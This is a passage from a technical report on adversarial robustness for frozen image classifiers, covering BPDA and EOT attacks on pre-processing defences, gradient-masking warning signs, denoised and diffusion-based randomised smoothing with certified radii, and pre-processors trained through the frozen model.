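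- cropping and rescaling the image
- reducing the number of grey levels
- JPEG compression
- dropping random pixels and filling the gaps smoothly (total variance minimisation)
- rebuilding the image from small patches of clean photographs (image quilting).

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed a way around the missing gradient. Let g be the pre-processor and f the classifier, so that the system computes f(g(x)). By the chain rule, the gradient for the image is the gradient of the loss with respect to g(x), multiplied by the derivative of g. If g rounds its input, that derivative is zero almost everywhere, the product is zero, and PGD never moves. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) replaces only the derivative of g. Each step of the attack goes as follows:

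1. The attacker passes the current image through the real pre-processor and the real classifier and computes the loss.
2. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to g(x), the image that the classifier actually received.
3. They carry this gradient back to the original image through a differentiable substitute for g. The simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input. Its derivative is 1, so the gradient passes through unchanged.
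4. They take an ordinary PGD step with this gradient and project the result back into the budget.

The four-pixel classifier from the beginning of this report can serve as an example. Its weights are (1, −2, 3, −2), and a positive score means "cat". Suppose that a pre-processor now rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.05. The image (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2) is unaffected by the rounding and still scores 0.2. Ordinary PGD gets a gradient of zero and stops. With the identity as the substitute, the attacker gets the same signs as before, (−1, +1, −1, +1), and uses the same budget of 0.03 and step of 0.02:

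- After one step the image is (0.58, 0.62, 0.38, 0.22). The pre-processor rounds this back to the original, and the score stays at 0.2.
- After the second step and the projection, the image is (0.57, 0.63, 0.37, 0.23). The pre-processor rounds this to (0.55, 0.65, 0.35, 0.25). The score is −0.2, and the answer is "dog".

Without the pre-processor, the same image scored −0.04. The rounding therefore made this attack stronger, because it enlarged each change from 0.03 to 0.05.

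The identity is a good substitute because the pre-processor's output stays close to its input. Rounding here changes a value by at most 0.025. If the attacker raises a pixel value from 0.41 to 0.61, the output must rise by between 0.15 and 0.25, so its average slope over that distance is between 0.75 and 1.25, even though the slope at almost every point is zero. The approximation is rougher over shorter distances, so individual steps can be wrong or have no effect, and BPDA often needs more steps than PGD would on a differentiable network.

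The identity can also be a poor approximation. An ideal denoiser would turn every slightly altered version of an image into the same clean image, so its output would stay the same under the attacker's changes, while the identity's output would change with them. If BPDA with the identity fails, the denoiser may be good or the substitute may be bad, so the evaluator has to try a better substitute before drawing a conclusion. BPDA allows any differentiable function that resembles g, but the attacker must use it only on the backward pass. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that using the substitute on the forward pass too made the attack far weaker and sometimes useless.

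BPDA with the identity also requires little knowledge of the defence. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the attacker doesn't need to know what a fixed transformation does, as long as they can run it.

### Randomised defences and EOT

Cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting also involve random choices, which the attacker cannot know in advance. A perturbation tuned to one random crop may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles this by attacking the average. At each step:

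1. The attacker draws several random versions of the transformation, for example ten different crops.
2. They apply each one to the current image and compute a gradient for each.
3. They average the gradients, take a PGD step with the average, and draw new versions for the next step.

This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. If five random crops give gradients of +3, −1, +2, −2 and +3 for one pixel value, an attacker who uses a single crop has a two-in-five chance of moving that pixel the wrong way. The average is +1, so an attacker who averages all five moves it the right way. If the transformation is also non-differentiable, the attacker uses BPDA to compute each gradient.

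Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT against cropping, BPDA against JPEG and grey-level reduction, and both against total variance minimisation and quilting. They also attacked two other pre-processors from the same year. One resizes the image at random and pads it with zeros. Its developers had dismissed an attack over many random patterns as computationally impossible. The other, PixelDefend, uses a generative model to replace the image with a more probable one nearby.

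| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in earlier tests (%) | Accuracy under BPDA, EOT or both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest of the five transformations | ImageNet | over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR10 | 46 | 9 |

The new attack on the five transformations used the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. The other two rows use a budget of about 8/255. Athalye and Carlini applied BPDA in the same way to Pixel Deflection, which swaps random pixels for their neighbours and then denoises the result. Pixel Deflection's accuracy also fell to 0%, at a budget of 4/255.

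Defense-GAN replaces an image with the closest one that a generator network can produce. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time on MNIST, but they also showed that the generator itself can produce adversarial examples. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave these unchanged, so the real system's accuracy under attack comes from its imperfections. This also undermines MagNet's assumption that adversarial examples lie off the manifold of natural images and become harmless when moved back onto it.

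EOT multiplies the attacker's computation by the number of random draws. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. But the extra computation can still prevent a proper evaluation. *DRIFT* (2025), which introduces a newer transformation defence, reports that BPDA combined with EOT again reduced JPEG's accuracy to 0% on all four classifiers tested. The same attack needed more memory than was available to run on DiffPure, which purifies images with a diffusion model.

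### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness, and found that seven depended on gradient masking, that is, on leaving the attack without a useful gradient. They broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and they could not reduce the accuracy claimed for either. They list several signs that an evaluation has gone wrong:

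- **A stronger attack leaves higher accuracy.** PGD takes many small steps and should do at least as well as an attack that takes one large step. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- **A huge budget does not bring accuracy close to zero.** If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same flat grey. A classifier that still scores well at that budget has faced a broken attack.
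- **A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.** Every change that fits a small budget also fits a larger one.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** The white-box attacker has all the information that the black-box attacker has, and more.
- **Random search finds adversarial examples that PGD misses.** Athalye, Carlini and Wagner suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.

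The fourth sign appeared in the published results for thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR10 under their white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another model. BPDA later reduced accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

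The same signs can appear when the gradients are usable but the attacker has ignored the defence. In Meng and Chen's CIFAR10 results, increasing the budget of one l2 attack from 0.25 to 0.50 raised MagNet's accuracy from 76.3% to 83.3%, probably because the attack ignored the detectors, which catch larger changes more easily. One version of HGD, trained with class labels, scored 73.2% under the direct attacks at 16/255 and 71.1% under the transferred ones. It had been trained on attacks made on the same classifier, so its training data contained more examples like the direct attacks. These signs therefore show that an attack was too weak, but they don't identify the cause. Their absence doesn't prove that a defence is robust, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner say that the list may not cover every case.

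### Two denoisers from late 2025

Developers still publish learned denoisers without testing them against an attacker who knows about them. In *Trans-defense*, Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025) observe that adversarial perturbations mostly affect the fine detail of an image. Their denoiser uses a wavelet transform to separate each image into a coarse version and three layers of detail. A transformer network then processes the coarse and fine parts together, at three scales, and rebuilds the image. The denoiser keeps the fine detail because the classifier needs it even for clean images, although deleting it would remove much of the perturbation. Pramanick and colleagues then retrain the classifier on denoised images.

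A user with a frozen model can't retrain it. On CIFAR10, accuracy under four standard attacks was about 84% with retraining and between 69% and 75% without it. The undefended classifier scored 92.1% on clean images and as little as 1.3% under attack.

All four attacks follow the classifier's gradient, in one step or several. Pramanick and colleagues report no attack that used BPDA or was designed against the denoiser and classifier together, so their results apply to an oblivious attacker. The CIFAR10 results without retraining also show the first sign of a weak evaluation, because accuracy was higher under PGD (74.8%) than under the one-step attack (71.7%). The denoiser is a differentiable network, so an evaluator could run PGD through the whole system, as Athalye and Carlini did with HGD.

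Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, put a very small auto-encoder in front of YOLOv5, a network that finds and labels objects in images. They trained it on about 18,000 clean photographs of vehicles, using a pixel loss of the kind that HGD had replaced. For the attack they used Perlin noise, a smooth pattern from computer graphics that requires no knowledge of the model. Their measure is mean average precision (mAP), which rewards both correct labels and accurately placed boxes and has a maximum of 1:

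| Images | mAP | mAP, loose box placement | mAP, strict box placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.289 | 0.486 | 0.300 |
| With Perlin noise | 0.164 | 0.278 | 0.168 |
| With Perlin noise, then the auto-encoder | 0.170 | 0.308 | 0.160 |

The auto-encoder recovered about 5% of the lost mAP. Under the strict criterion, it slightly worsened the result, which Song and colleagues attribute to the loss of fine detail. They did not measure its effect on clean images, where the same loss of detail could also reduce accuracy.

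The attacker in this test is weaker than an oblivious PGD attacker, since the noise doesn't depend on YOLOv5. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one noise setting and did not consider an attacker who knows about the auto-encoder. Their review of earlier work describes non-differentiable and random transformations as difficult to circumvent, seven years after BPDA and EOT reduced the accuracy of several such defences to zero.

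## Denoised smoothing: a denoiser with a provable guarantee

The denoisers in the previous section scored well until someone designed a better attack. Denoised smoothing also puts a denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier, but it comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The proof holds even if the attacker knows all the weights of both networks. However, the defender has to run the system many times on each image, and the proof covers only small changes.

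### The majority vote and its certified radius

The method builds on randomised smoothing, which turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image x, the defender makes many copies of it, adds fresh random noise to each, runs f on all of them and takes the most common answer. In symbols:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P[ f(x + δ) = c ], where δ ~ N(0, σ²I)

The Gaussian noise δ adds to each pixel value a separate draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 means a typical change of about 64 grey levels, which makes the picture very grainy.

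This noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so the noisy copies of x and of a slightly altered image x′ have almost the same distribution. f must therefore give each answer about as often on one set as on the other. If a class wins the vote on x by a wide enough margin, it must also win the vote on x′.

In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out exactly how far the image can move before the winner might change. Let p be the probability that f gives the winning class on a noisy copy. In the worst case, f gives that class on one side of a flat boundary and a single other class on the far side, and the attacker moves the image straight towards the boundary. After a move of l2 length r, the probability has fallen from p to

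Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The class keeps its majority while this value is above one half, which is true for every r smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

This is the certified radius. The defender can't compute p exactly, so they use the votes to estimate a lower bound that holds with a stated confidence, usually 99.9%. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) gives a slightly more general formula that also uses the probability of the runner-up class.

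Suppose σ is 0.25 and the lower bound on p is 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, R is about 0.32. If the attacker moves the image by 0.2, the winning class's probability can drop no lower than 68%, and at 0.32 it can drop no lower than 50%.

The number of copies also limits the radius. If all 100 copies get the same answer, the 99.9% lower bound on p is only 0.933, and with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.375. If 10,000 copies all agree, the bound rises to 0.9993 and the radius to 0.80. A defender who wants a much larger radius has to add more noise, which makes the copies harder to classify.

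In use, the defender receives an image that an attacker may have altered, and doesn't have the original. The certificate still works because, if R for the received image is larger than the attacker's budget, the original lies within that radius and g gives both images the same answer.

### What the certificate does not cover

The radius is an l2 length, while most attacks in this report use an l-infinity budget. On the 224 by 224 image described earlier, a budget of 8/255 allows a change with an l2 length of about 12.2, some 38 times the radius of 0.32 in the example. Even changing every value by one grey level gives an l2 length of 1.52, which exceeds that radius. With σ = 1 and 10,000 unanimous copies, the radius is still only 3.2.

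A small l2 radius covers some visible changes if they are concentrated in a few pixel values. For example, a radius of 0.5 allows a single value to move by half its range. But a sticker on an object or a rotation of the image usually changes too many values to fall within that radius. Salman and colleagues note that other kinds of noise give certificates for other norms, and that the denoiser would then have to learn to remove that noise.

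The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a radius of at least a given size. The guarantee applies only to the vote over many noisy copies, so a user who adds noise, denoises and classifies just once has no guarantee.

### Why an ordinary classifier needs the denoiser

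The proof works for any f, but the radius is useful only if f classifies noisy images accurately, which ordinary classifiers don't. Salman and colleagues applied randomised smoothing to a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. At the noise level they used to certify a radius of 0.5, the vote was right on only 12% of clean images, and certified accuracy was 4%. On CIFAR10, a ResNet-110 scored about 9%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

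The usual remedy is to train the classifier on noisy images, which rules out a frozen model. Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser D in front of the classifier f and take the vote over f(D(x + δ)). For a user with a frozen backbone, f is the backbone and head together. Since D and f together form a classifier, the proof applies unchanged.

The denoiser has an easier task than those in the previous section because it has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added at a chosen strength, rather than find and remove an attacker's perturbation. The guarantee comes from the noise and the vote, so it holds even if the denoiser is as easy to attack as Gu and Rigazio's auto-encoder was.

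Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level and compared two losses:

- **Pixel error** is the average of ‖D(x + δ) − x‖², the squared difference between the denoised image and the clean one.
- **Agreement with the classifier**, which they call the stability objective, is the cross-entropy between f's class probabilities on D(x + δ) and the class that f assigns to the clean image x. It needs no human labels, and using the true labels instead made little difference.

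As with HGD, the classifier-based loss generally worked better, although it left strange artefacts in the images. Training with it from scratch on ImageNet took too much compute, so Salman and colleagues trained on pixel error first and then fine-tuned with the classifier-based loss. For ResNet-50 this took about 51 hours on four V100 GPUs.

The agreement loss needs gradients through the classifier. If the defender can't get them, Salman and colleagues compute the loss on surrogates, which are other classifiers whose weights they can read, and then place the finished denoiser in front of the real one. The table shows certified accuracy for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 as surrogates in the query-only case:

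| l2 radius | No denoiser (%) | Denoiser, query-only (%) | Denoiser, white-box (%) | Classifier trained on noisy images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32 | 48 | 50 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 31 | 33 | 52 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 12 | 14 | 39 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 29 |

Certified accuracy on ImageNet was only about two points lower without access to the gradients, though the surrogates there were closely related to the target. The drop was larger on CIFAR10, from 56% to 45% at radius 0.25. Clean accuracy also falls as the noise increases. The white-box system classified 67% of clean images correctly at the noise level used for the smallest radius and 38% at the level used for the largest.

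Salman and colleagues then tested the method on four commercial services (Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon AWS and Clarifai). They sent each service 100 noisy copies of each of 100 ImageNet photographs, with σ = 0.25. On all four services, certified accuracy was higher with a denoiser than without, and denoisers fine-tuned on surrogates generally did best. But with only 100 copies, the certified radius stays below about 0.375 at 99.9% confidence, however good the denoiser is. Salman and colleagues kept the number low because of their budget, and found that 1,000 copies per image gave better certificates for Azure.

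### ZO-AE-DS: training the denoiser with queries alone

A surrogate has to resemble the real model, but a customer of a specialised service, such as a medical one, may not know which models do. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, train the denoiser without a surrogate, using only the outputs of the model they want to protect.

The defender uses zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates a gradient from changes in the output. The defender raises one input value by a small step, here 0.005, and records the change in the loss. If the loss rises from 1.200 to 1.203, the slope for that value is about 0.6. A full gradient for one CIFAR10 image takes 3,072 extra queries in every training step, one for each value. The defender can save queries by moving many values at once in random directions, but the estimate becomes noisier. Its variance grows in proportion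 to d/q, where d is the number of values and q the number of directions.

Zhang and colleagues reduce d with an auto-encoder, which gives their method its name, ZO-AE-DS (zeroth-order auto-encoder-based denoised smoothing). The system computes

answer = f( decoder( encoder( D(x + δ) ) ) )

The encoder compresses the denoised image to a code of 192 numbers, and the decoder turns the code back into an image for the classifier. Training works as follows:

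1. The defender trains the auto-encoder on its own to reproduce clean images, then freezes the decoder and treats it as part of the black box.
2. For each noisy training image, they compute the code and nudge its 192 numbers one at a time. This gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the code.
3. They pass this gradient back through the encoder and denoiser in the ordinary way, since they have the weights of both, and update those weights.

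Zhang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR10 with a ResNet-110:

| Training method | Clean (%) | Radius 0.25 (%) | Radius 0.5 (%) | Radius 0.75 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, no auto-encoder | 71.8 | 51.7 | 30.2 | 11.9 |
| White-box, with auto-encoder | 76.0 | 59.1 | 38.5 | 18.2 |
| 192 queries, no auto-encoder | 44.8 | 19.2 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 192 queries, with auto-encoder (ZO-AE-DS) | 72.2 | 54.9 | 35.5 | 16.4 |

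ZO-AE-DS even beats white-box training without the auto-encoder, probably because compression smooths the image a little more. However, the advantage is smaller than it looks, since Salman and colleagues report 41% at radius 0.5 for their white-box denoiser with the best noise level for that radius.

The method does worse on larger images, which need stronger compression. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues compressed each image about 130-fold, to 1,152 numbers. Clean accuracy was 63.6%, compared with 89.3% for white-box training without an auto-encoder. White-box training with the auto-encoder reached 71.1%, so most of the loss comes from the compression and the rest from the estimated gradients. The researchers lacked the computing resources to test the method on the full ImageNet.

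The number of queries is a bigger obstacle for anyone who pays for them. One epoch on CIFAR10 took about 29 minutes, compared with one minute for white-box training. The full schedule has 600 epochs, each with 193 queries for each of the 50,000 training images, or nearly six billion queries in total. At a hundredth of a cent per query, they would cost more than $500,000. The method is therefore better suited to an organisation that runs the model on its own machines but can't inspect its internals than to a customer of a commercial service.

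### Diffusion models as ready-made denoisers

A diffusion model generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it in many steps. It is trained to remove Gaussian noise at all levels, so it can serve as the denoiser in denoised smoothing. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier, without any further training.

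The noise has to match what the model saw in training. At step t of its schedule, a diffusion model expects an image of the form √α·x + √(1−α)·noise, where α shrinks as t grows. The defender therefore looks up the step at which

σ² = (1 − α) / α

Denoised smoothing with a diffusion model adds noise of size σ to the image, multiplies the result by √α, and runs the denoiser. Diffusion models usually use pixel values from −1 to 1 rather than 0 to 1, so σ = 0.25 becomes 0.5, and the matching α is 0.8.

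Carlini and colleagues run the denoiser only once per copy and use its estimate of the clean image. The usual multi-step process adds fresh noise at each step and fills in details that were not in the original. The result looks more realistic, but the classifier labels it correctly less often. A newer sampler that adds no fresh noise did better than a single pass on CIFAR10, but it needed 35 runs of the denoiser per copy.

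On ImageNet, they used a classifier called BEiT, which has 305 million parameters and scores 88.6% without any defence. The table gives certified accuracy at each noise level:

| Noise σ | Clean (%) | Radius 0.5 (%) | Radius 1.0 (%) | Radius 1.5 (%) | Radius 2.0 (%) | Radius 3.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

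The zeros appear because 10,000 copies can certify a radius of at most about 3.2 times σ. At radius 0.5, the best earlier method of any kind had certified 57%, using a specially trained classifier. At radius 3.0, specially trained classifiers still did better, by up to ten percentage points.

Much of this progress comes from the classifier. On CIFAR10 at radius 0.5, Salman and colleagues certified 41% of test images with a ResNet-110 and a denoiser trained for it. Carlini and colleagues certified 63.0% with a large vision transformer and 55.7% with a smaller network trained only on CIFAR10. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports only 45.2% with the same diffusion model in front of a ResNet-110. A strong backbone seems to be less affected by the errors the denoiser leaves behind, which is encouraging for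 users of foundation models.

Training the diffusion model on many noise levels also helps. Carlini and colleagues trained several denoisers on CIFAR10 and tested them at σ = 0.5. Clean accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only at that noise level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range. The defender can also change σ later without training a new denoiser.

### Covariate shift after denoising

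The denoised images still differ from the clean images that the classifier learned from. Hedayatnia and colleagues call this covariate shift, the general term for a change in a model's inputs between training and use. They trace it to the diffusion model's estimate of the noise. If ε is the noise that the defender actually added, before scaling, and ε̂ is the model's estimate, then

denoised image = x + σ · (ε − ε̂)

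A perfect estimate would recover x exactly. Any error in the estimate stays in the image, multiplied by σ. More noise also hides more of the image, which makes estimation harder. On 3,000 CIFAR10 images, the distance between the clean and denoised versions grew steadily with σ.

Carlini and colleagues had already reduced the problem by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues make those images harder to classify, using a form of adversarial training that targets the noise the defence adds. They draw random noise, adjust it with a PGD-style step to raise the classifier's loss, denoise the resulting image and train the classifier on it.

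They tested it on ImageNet with a smaller version of BEiT. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 62% with the original classifier, 68% after ordinary fine-tuning and 74% after their fine-tuning. At radius 3.0, the figures were 13%, 22% and 29%. These results come from only 100 images, so a single image changes a figure by one percentage point. The order was the same on 500 CIFAR10 images, with 45.2%, 57.0% and 62.8% at radius 0.5.

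A user whose backbone must stay frozen cannot use either kind of fine-tuning. One alternative is to train the diffusion model for agreement with the classifier, as Salman and colleagues did with their smaller denoisers, but Hedayatnia and colleagues consider this expensive and often impractical. A user could also train only the head on denoised images, though neither group reports trying this.

### The cost in model calls

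An ordinary pre-processor runs once per image. To certify one ImageNet photograph, Salman and colleagues ran the denoiser and classifier on 100 noisy copies to pick the likely top class and on another 10,000 to estimate its probability, for a total of about 20,000 network runs. Carlini and colleagues also used 10,000 copies per image on ImageNet, and 100,000 on CIFAR10.

On CIFAR10, their system processed 825 noisy copies per second on an A100 GPU, so one certificate took about two minutes. On ImageNet, they report 1.5 seconds per image. If that is the time for each noisy copy, one certificate takes about four hours.

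A defender who wants only the answer for each new image can measure certified accuracy once on a test set and then use far fewer copies per image. The standard procedure declines to answer if the top class's lead could be due to chance. At a 0.1% risk of error, the defender needs at least eleven copies, because ten identical votes would still occur 0.2% of the time if two classes were equally likely. Closer votes need more copies. For the customer of a paid service, even eleven copies multiply the bill by eleven.

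### Tasks beyond classification

Foundation models also estimate depth, outline objects and search for similar images. The certificate in this form relies on a vote among a fixed set of classes, so it doesn't apply to a depth in metres or a list of search results. The denoiser can still run in front of such tasks, and Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, measured how much it reduces performance on them. They put a diffusion model in front of DINOv2, with one noisy copy per image and no vote, so their results concern the denoiser and not the certificate.

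They tested two noise levels, near the ends of the useful range. On the diffusion model's standard schedule, these come to roughly σ = 0.02, or six grey levels, and σ = 1. The attack is PGD with a budget of 3/255, run through the denoiser and the model together. The results are for the smallest DINOv2:

| Task | No defence, clean | Low noise, clean | Low noise, attacked | High noise, clean | High noise, attacked |
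|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy (%) | 94.9 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 80.6 | 64.5 |
| Segmentation score (%) | 79.3 | 79.0 | 12.4 | 61.3 | 52.4 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 6.1 | 0.79 | 1.1 |
| Image retrieval score (%) | 84.5 | 83.8 | 0.5 | 62.0 | 54.6 |

Low noise barely reduces accuracy on clean inputs, but it also gives almost no protection. Under attacks that ignored the denoiser, classification accuracy at this noise level was 46.3% with PGD but only 2.2% with the Structure Invariant Attack.

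High noise removes much of the attacker's perturbation, but it also removes some of the image content. In one example, the boat in a photograph disappeared from the segmentation map. Larger backbones did not avoid the loss. The largest DINOv2's classification accuracy fell from 97.5% to 83.5%, and its depth error rose by 57%.

Accuracy under the high-noise defence still fell by 16 points when the attack included the denoiser, although Belousov and colleagues describe the defence as effective against every attack they tried. That attack drew only one random noise pattern per step, so averaging over many draws, as EOT does, might lower accuracy further. They also did not test intermediate noise levels as defences. Carlini and colleagues lost only about six points of clean accuracy on ImageNet at σ = 0.25, so an intermediate level might also reduce performance less on these other tasks.

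## Pre-processors trained through the frozen model

Some of the denoisers above were trained using the frozen classifier. HGD's developers compared the classifier's outputs on denoised and clean images, but computed their adversarial examples only once, before training. Salman and colleagues used a similar loss with random noise in place of an attack. A developer can instead use adversarial training, attacking the pre-processor and the model together at every training step but updating only the pre-processor's weights.

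### The objective

Let g_φ be the pre-processor with weights φ, and let f be the frozen backbone and head. The developer solves

min over φ of the average of [ L(f(g_φ(x + δ*)), y) + λ · ‖g_φ(x + δ*) − x‖² ]

where δ* is the perturbation within the budget that makes the first term, the loss of the whole pipeline, as large as possible. Each training step has two parts:

1. The developer runs PGD through g and f together to approximate δ*.
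2. They compute the loss on the attacked image, pass the gradient back through f without changing its weights, and use it to update φ.

The second term is the reconstruction error. Without it, the pre-processor could turn images into patterns that only this particular f classifies correctly. The developer chooses λ, the weight given to this term.

In *Empirical Robustification of Pre-Trained Classifiers*, Norouzzadeh, Lin and colleagues (2021) used these two kinds of loss to train an image-to-image network placed in front of a pre-trained classifier. They report higher accuracy under attack than with denoised smoothing, and their system doesn't need a vote over many noisy copies of the image. Unlike denoised smoothing, however, it doesn't come with a proof of robustness.

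Part 2 requires gradients through f, so the developer needs the model's weights. A customer of a paid service could estimate the gradients from queries, as Zhang and colleagues did for denoised smoothing. But their method needs only one gradient per image, which takes 193 queries, because its training loop doesn't include an attack. Ten attack steps and one update would require eleven gradients, or more than 2,100 queries, each time an image is used in training.

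### The robustness degradation effect

In 2014, Gu and Rigazio found that their auto-encoder made a classifier easier to attack. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, found the same problem in newer denoisers and named it the robustness degradation effect. They used classifiers that were already adversarially trained. The effect is easy to see in these classifiers because they keep some accuracy under a strong attack, which a pre-processor can then reduce, whereas an ordinary classifier's accuracy is close to zero with or without one.

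Zhou and colleagues trained three existing pre-processors in front of a ResNet-18 hardened with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. They then attacked each complete pipeline on CIFAR10 at 8/255, with full access to the pre-processor and the classifier. APE-G is the generator from APE-GAN, NRP is another learned purifier, and JATP is Zhou and colleagues' method. The last two columns give results for a second ResNet-18, hardened with Mądry and colleagues' method, which was not used to train the pre-processors.

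| Pre-processor | First model, AutoAttack (%) | Second model, clean (%) | Second model, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 82.4 | 43.3 |
| APE-G | 16.4 | 82.5 | 27.4 |
| HGD | 17.4 | 82.6 | 7.9 |
| NRP | 18.5 | 82.4 | 13.7 |
| JATP | 43.3 | 83.7 | 41.7 |

The three older pre-processors removed more than half of the first model's robust accuracy but left clean accuracy almost unchanged, so a user who tested only clean images would not notice the loss.

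Zhou and colleagues give two causes, the first of which is the training data. Adversarial examples computed on the classifier alone don't change as the pre-processor changes, so the pre-processor never trains against perturbations aimed at it. When Zhou and colleagues retrained APE-G and HGD on examples computed through the whole pipeline, robust accuracy rose but stayed below that of the classifier on its own.

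The second cause is that the pre-processor can enlarge a perturbation. In one test, the average distance between attacked and clean images, measured as the sum of absolute pixel changes, rose from 7.51 before pre-processing to 18.68 after it, so the classifier received a change about two and a half times as large as the attacker's. A model hardened against perturbations of 8/255 can't be expected to withstand the enlarged change.

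### JATP's attack on the features

JATP stands for joint adversarial training based pre-processing. In its main version, the classifier stays frozen and only the pre-processor learns. Its training attack ignores the class label. It looks for the perturbation that moves the features in a middle layer of the classifier as far as possible from those of the clean image:

δ* = the δ within the budget that maximises d( h(x + δ), h(x) )

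Here h is that layer's output for the pre-processed input, and d is a distance. Zhou and colleagues chose this attack because a defence trained on label-based attacks can overfit to the perturbations those attacks produce. They chose a middle layer because early layers capture only simple patterns and the last layers are too closely tied to the labels.

The loss has three parts:

- **Classification.** This part combines the usual cross-entropy, −log p(correct class), with −log(1 − p(strongest wrong class)). If the correct class has probability 0.6 and the strongest wrong one 0.3, the total is 0.51 + 0.36 = 0.87. If a single wrong class takes the whole remaining 0.4, the total rises to 1.02.
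- **Feature distance.** This is the squared difference between the classifier's features for the pre-processed attacked image and the pre-processed clean image. It counts for more when the system is unsure about the clean image.
- **Pixel distance.** This keeps the output close to the clean image. Zhou and colleagues found that leaving it out mainly harmed transfer to other classifiers, while leaving out either of the other parts sharply reduced robustness.

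JATP avoids most of the loss of robustness that older pre-processors caused, but classifiers were still slightly more robust without it. On the first model, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.8 points lower with JATP than without it. Zhou and colleagues also moved JATP to three other hardened classifiers and ran three attacks on each. In all nine tests, JATP lowered accuracy, by 0.5 to 2.7 points. Clean accuracy, however, rose by up to 1.3 points.

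The transfer tests may also overstate the pre-processors' robustness, because they didn't include AutoAttack. On the first model, APE-G's accuracy was 34.9% under PGD but only 16.4% under AutoAttack.

### Protecting an ordinary classifier

Frozen foundation models are usually not hardened against adversarial examples. Cann, Colbert and Amer (2022) point out in *Robust Transferable Feature Extractors* that anyone who already has a robust classifier has little need for a pre-processor. They trained their pre-processor, the RTFE, through an ordinary ResNet-18.

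The RTFE is a U-net adapted from HGD's. Its loss compares the class scores for the attacked and pre-processed image, f(g(x + δ)), with the classifier's scores for the clean image without pre-processing, f(x). Cann and colleagues use the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small differences and linear for large ones, so that a few extreme scores don't dominate training. They compute δ with PGD through both the RTFE and the classifier.

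The test attack was a 20-step PGD, also through both networks. The comparison is with a ResNet-18 that Cann and colleagues adversarially trained in full:

| Test images | No defence (%) | Adversarial training (%) | RTFE, frozen classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, clean | 94.8 | 84.1 | 75.9 |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | 19.1 | 76.3 | 69.4 |
| CIFAR10, 4/255 | 2.6 | 67.2 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | 0.0 | 49.1 | 49.9 |
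| CIFAR100, clean | 75.3 | 55.2 | 53.4 |
| CIFAR100, 2/255 | 6.0 | 45.5 | 39.4 |
| CIFAR100, 4/255 | 0.5 | 37.0 | 29.3 |
| CIFAR100, 8/255 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 17.7 |

On CIFAR10, the RTFE matched the robustness of adversarial training at the largest budget without changing the classifier's weights. It lost 19 points of clean accuracy, compared with 11 for adversarial training. On CIFAR100, it lost slightly more clean accuracy than adversarial training and was clearly less robust.

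These results look more reliable than those of the early denoisers. The RTFE contains no random or non-differentiable steps, and Cann and colleagues checked for gradient masking. One-step attacks did less harm than PGD, a budget of 32/255 pushed accuracy below random guessing, and using 100 steps with five restarts lowered accuracy only marginally at 8/255. However, they don't report AutoAttack results, and the gap Zhou and colleagues found for APE-G shows that AutoAttack can matter even when PGD has usable gradients.

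### Moving a pre-processor to another model

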